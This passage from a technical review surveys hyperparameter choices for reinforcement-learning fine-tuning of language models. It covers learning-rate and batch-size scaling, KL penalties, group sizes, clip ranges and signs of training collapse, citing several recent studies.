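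A KL penalty of 0.05 made the largest difference. Normalising and clipping the rewards helped for a while, but training still seemed likely to collapse in longer runs. Changing PPO's clip range had little effect. An entropy bonus could also stabilise training, but it needed a cut-off, and changing that cut-off by 10% made training collapse. Training the critic before the policy made the early updates steadier, whether the critic started from the reward model or from the same model as the policy. Training with the combined recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. The goal of these experiments was stability rather than the best final quality, and many used only a subset of the data.

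In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. Instead of searching for learning rates, they used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for imitation, reward modelling and PPO, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Their learning rate was 3 to 30 times higher than the best PPO rates in the Google benchmark, so a rate that works well in one setup may work poorly in another.

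Much of the paper concerns details that few people would think of as settings, such as turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token different probabilities on two passes, so PPO's importance ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Another detail is giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that does not finish, because the reward model learned to score only finished ones. Normalising the rewards lowered the win rate, mainly because it made the summaries shorter. At equal length, the results were similar with and without normalisation.

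Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet these runs had higher total rewards than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and some summaries ran words together. All four runs used the same settings, so a single run per setting can be misleading. The 1-billion-parameter reward models were also poor, agreeing with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest. Better reward models might have prevented the failures without any change to β.

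### Settings that change the ceiling

Large models make a full search unaffordable. Runs in the Google benchmark took about nine hours each on one of Google's chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their main comparisons, so a grid of just 81 such runs would take 1.3 million GPU-hours. They instead fitted a curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest:

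score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. These parameters separate settings that change the final result from those that change only how soon training gets there.

The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. The table gives the fitted values for some of the changes. Three runs with identical settings suggested an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling.

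| Change | Ceiling A | C_mid, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (batch of 768, 16 responses per prompt, 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 8 responses per prompt, same batch | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 24 responses per prompt, same batch | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 32 responses per prompt, same batch | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per response | 0.645 | 11,272 |

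A larger batch and longer responses made early progress slower but let performance level off at a higher point. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the default run has made 70% of its eventual gain and the run with a batch of 2,048 only 15%. A trainer who tuned the batch size with short runs would choose the smaller batch, even for a long final run.

One numerical detail mattered more than any of these changes. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced the mismatch between the generation and training programs. In the final recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. How much a setting matters therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and a numerical fault can look like poor tuning.

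### Learning rate and batch size

Most trainers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If noise dominates the gradient, that size falls as one over the square root of the batch size, so the useful part of each step grows with the square root. But the number of steps for a given number of samples falls in proportion to the batch size. Progress per sample is therefore proportional to

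learning rate/√(batch size)

Progress per sample stays the same if the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose at nearly the same rate per sample for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The rule failed at 2,048 prompts and above. The size of the gradient also no longer shrank as expected, which suggests that averaging had already removed most of the noise. PPO gave a similar result on another model.

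Doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate required 67% more samples to reach the same accuracy, rather than the 41% expected from the argument above. With the learning rate adjusted, larger batches reached the target accuracy up to 29% sooner on the same hardware, because generating many responses at once is more efficient.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, independently reached the same conclusion. At 8,192 responses per batch, square-root scaling worked better than a constant learning rate, which was slow, and linear scaling, which was unstable. Both teams used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for 1,024 responses. From that starting point, the square-root rule would give about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the batch of 512 that Huang and colleagues used, less than a quarter of the rate that worked for them. The rule is therefore useful only for adjusting a learning rate that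 is already good.

A high learning rate can be a good choice even if it makes the training curves noisier. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a rate above 10⁻⁶ made accuracy on school mathematics fluctuate more but reach a higher level. *What Broke & Why* gives a safe range of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for a 14-billion-parameter model and warns that 10⁻⁵ makes small models collapse. It also warns against holding the rate at its peak throughout training. Khatri and colleagues did so without trouble in a 7,400-step run, but their peak was only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

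### How many responses per prompt

Li and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 8 responses each gave about the same results as 64 prompts with 16. Khatri and colleagues also found that varying the number of responses per prompt between 8 and 32 had little effect when the batch size was fixed. But Cheng and colleagues, who tested up to 2,048 responses per prompt in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, found that the number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. On problems that the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, changing the number of responses per prompt moved the final score by 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for the number of prompts. On hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%.

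The wider range probably explains much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size grows with the computation available and then levels off. The best size reached 512 on the easier problems but levelled off earlier on hard ones, because large groups used too much computation on questions the model could not answer. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256.

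Memory often limits groups to a smaller size. According to *What Broke & Why*, one H100 can hold about 239 responses of 1,000 tokens but only 7 of 32,000. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* suggests a higher β to compensate for the noise of small groups. A higher β would limit the damage from a bad update but would not make the gradient more accurate. Using more prompts per batch would improve the gradient's accuracy.

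### KL weights and clip ranges

Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on easier problems, where the policy otherwise became too predictable to keep learning. On hard problems the two terms made training unstable, and removing them gave higher rewards. Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues found it essential, but their policy was exploiting errors in a learned reward model, and a program that checks numerical answers has fewer errors to exploit. Preference training relies on a learned judge, so Zheng and colleagues' result is probably the better guide.

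The studies also disagree about clipping. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO's clip range hardly mattered, while Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the performance ceiling. Raising the limit helped up to a point and then hurt. The results may differ because Khatri and colleagues trained for longer and on samples up to eight updates old, so the policy could move further between sampling and training. Clipping has little effect when few tokens reach the limit.

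Some losses are less sensitive to the limit on the importance ratio. CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues chose, caps a token's ratio but keeps its gradient, and caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results. GSPO's results also varied little once the limit was the right order of magnitude, which was hard to find. The original GSPO paper's scale of 10⁻⁴ worked poorly for Khatri and colleagues, while about 4 × 10⁻³ worked well. *What Broke & Why* recommends about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

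GSPO needs small limits because it averages the logarithms of the token ratios over a response. If each logarithm is typically 0.02 away from zero, the average over 1,000 independent tokens is typically only 0.0006 away, so GRPO's usual limit of 0.2 would never take effect. *What Broke & Why* reports that using that limit with GSPO made the computation fail immediately.

Removing the critic removes two settings, but *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) points out that GRPO can then be more sensitive to reward scaling, the clip limit, β and the group size, because it has no critic to reduce the noise.

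### Settings that have to move together

The learning rate and batch size are one linked pair. Others follow from the mathematics or from the earlier experiments.

| Change | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Batch four times as large | Double the learning rate |
| Twice as many updates between synchronisations | Halve the highest safe learning rate |
| Rewards multiplied by ten | Multiply β by ten |
| Token ratios replaced by an average over the response | Use much smaller clip limits |
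| Higher learning rate for the policy | Raise the critic's learning rate too |
| Learning rate halved | Halve the anchor rate |

The first two rules can conflict. If a trainer makes every batch four times as large and doubles the learning rate, the boundary that Song and colleagues found for stale samples implies that the generator needs new weights after half as many updates. But they did not vary the batch size, and the lower noise of larger batches might move the boundary.

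The rule for β matters when a trainer switches from a reward model to win rates. With seventy raters against thirty, β then has to be about a quarter as large to end at the same policy. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ but leaves a KL penalty in the loss unchanged, which shifts the balance between them just as multiplying β by σ would. If the win rates for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.004.

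Zheng and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to 3.3 times the policy's. The anchor rule follows from the anchor's delay. An anchor that moves 1% of the way to the policy at each update lags about 100 updates behind. At half the learning rate, the policy moves about half as far in that time, so the anchor pulls on it half as strongly unless the anchor also moves more slowly.

### Reading the training curves

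Reward can rise even when training is going badly, so Zheng and colleagues recommend also watching the KL divergence from the starting model, response length and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. In collapsed runs, KL divergence and length rose while perplexity fell. One failed model in the Google benchmark repeated the fragment "increa" for an entire answer.

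For long reasoning, Khatri and colleagues also recommend tracking the share of responses cut off by the length limit. With a batch of 768, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%, and performance did not recover by itself. With a batch of 2,048, training stayed stable at about 7%. Entropy was less informative, since it followed nearly the same path with both batch sizes even though the larger batch gave much better results. A collapse in entropy is still a warning, but small differences between runs are a poor guide to which will do better.

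The next table lists typical signs for each setting. The signs for the critic and anchor rates follow mainly from how the methods work, because the studies above did not vary these rates systematically.

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Reward and KL divergence barely change | Entropy collapses early, or the reward rises and suddenly falls |
| β | KL divergence keeps growing while independent judges see quality fall | KL divergence stays near zero and the reward levels off early |
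| Group size | The objective jumps about, and many groups have identical right-or-wrong rewards | Smooth but slow progress per sample |
| Batch size | Fast early progress, then an early plateau | More samples needed for the same score, with little further fall in gradient size |
| Clip range | Many clipped tokens, falling entropy and a low plateau | Extreme ratios and sudden drops in reward |
| Updates per batch | Stable training that spends most of its time generating text | More clipped tokens, fewer effective samples and eventually collapse |
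| Critic's learning rate | Prediction errors remain large as the policy changes | Predictions jump from batch to batch |
| Anchor rate | The policy stays close to an old anchor and improves slowly | The policy and anchor hardly differ, so the anchor has little effect |

Depending on the cause, the fix for a growing KL divergence may be a higher β, a lower learning rate or a better reward model. In the failed runs of Huang and colleagues, the reward model seems the most likely cause.

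### What may change when rewards are win rates

None of these studies used policy gradients to train on win rates against the current policy. Zheng et al. and Huang et al. used fixed reward models. The Google benchmark used fixed reward models and fixed rules. The three large scaling studies used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

In self-play the average reward is always one half, so the reward curve cannot show any of the rises, plateaus or collapses in the table, and a trainer cannot fit Khatri and colleagues' scaling curve to it. Instead, the trainer has to compare the model regularly with a fixed opponent, which requires extra judgements. The KL divergence, entropy, response length and share of unfinished responses can still be measured without extra judgements.

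The results on group size are the least likely to carry over from checkable answers to pairwise comparisons. A group of 512 responses needs 512 checks, but comparing every pair would take 130,816 judgements per prompt. Comparing each response with only a few others takes fewer judgements but gives noisier rewards, so the best group size would depend on the judge's price and accuracy as well as on the policy.

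The square-root rule is more likely to carry over, because it depends on noise in the gradient rather than on the source of the reward. Verdicts add noise, so the rule might even hold for larger batches than Li and colleagues found, but this is untested.

Spangher and colleagues' advice to choose between small steps and a strong KL penalty may fail if preferences are cyclic. In rock, paper, scissors, small steps still lead away from the equilibrium if there is no penalty towards the reference. A weak penalty towards the reference works only if the steps are also small enough. With β = 0.05, the stability condition from the section on moving targets requires η above about 0.81. η is the weight of the penalty for leaving the previous policy, so a larger η means smaller steps.

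Existing experiments on preference games vary few settings, but they suggest that some matter a great deal. Munos and colleagues got very different results from different mixtures of opponents. Nan and colleagues tested a regression method instead of a policy gradient, and it too was sensitive to its settings, doing far worse with larger steps and a smaller β. Replacing the policy gradient removes the critic and its settings, but the trainer still has to choose the step size and β.
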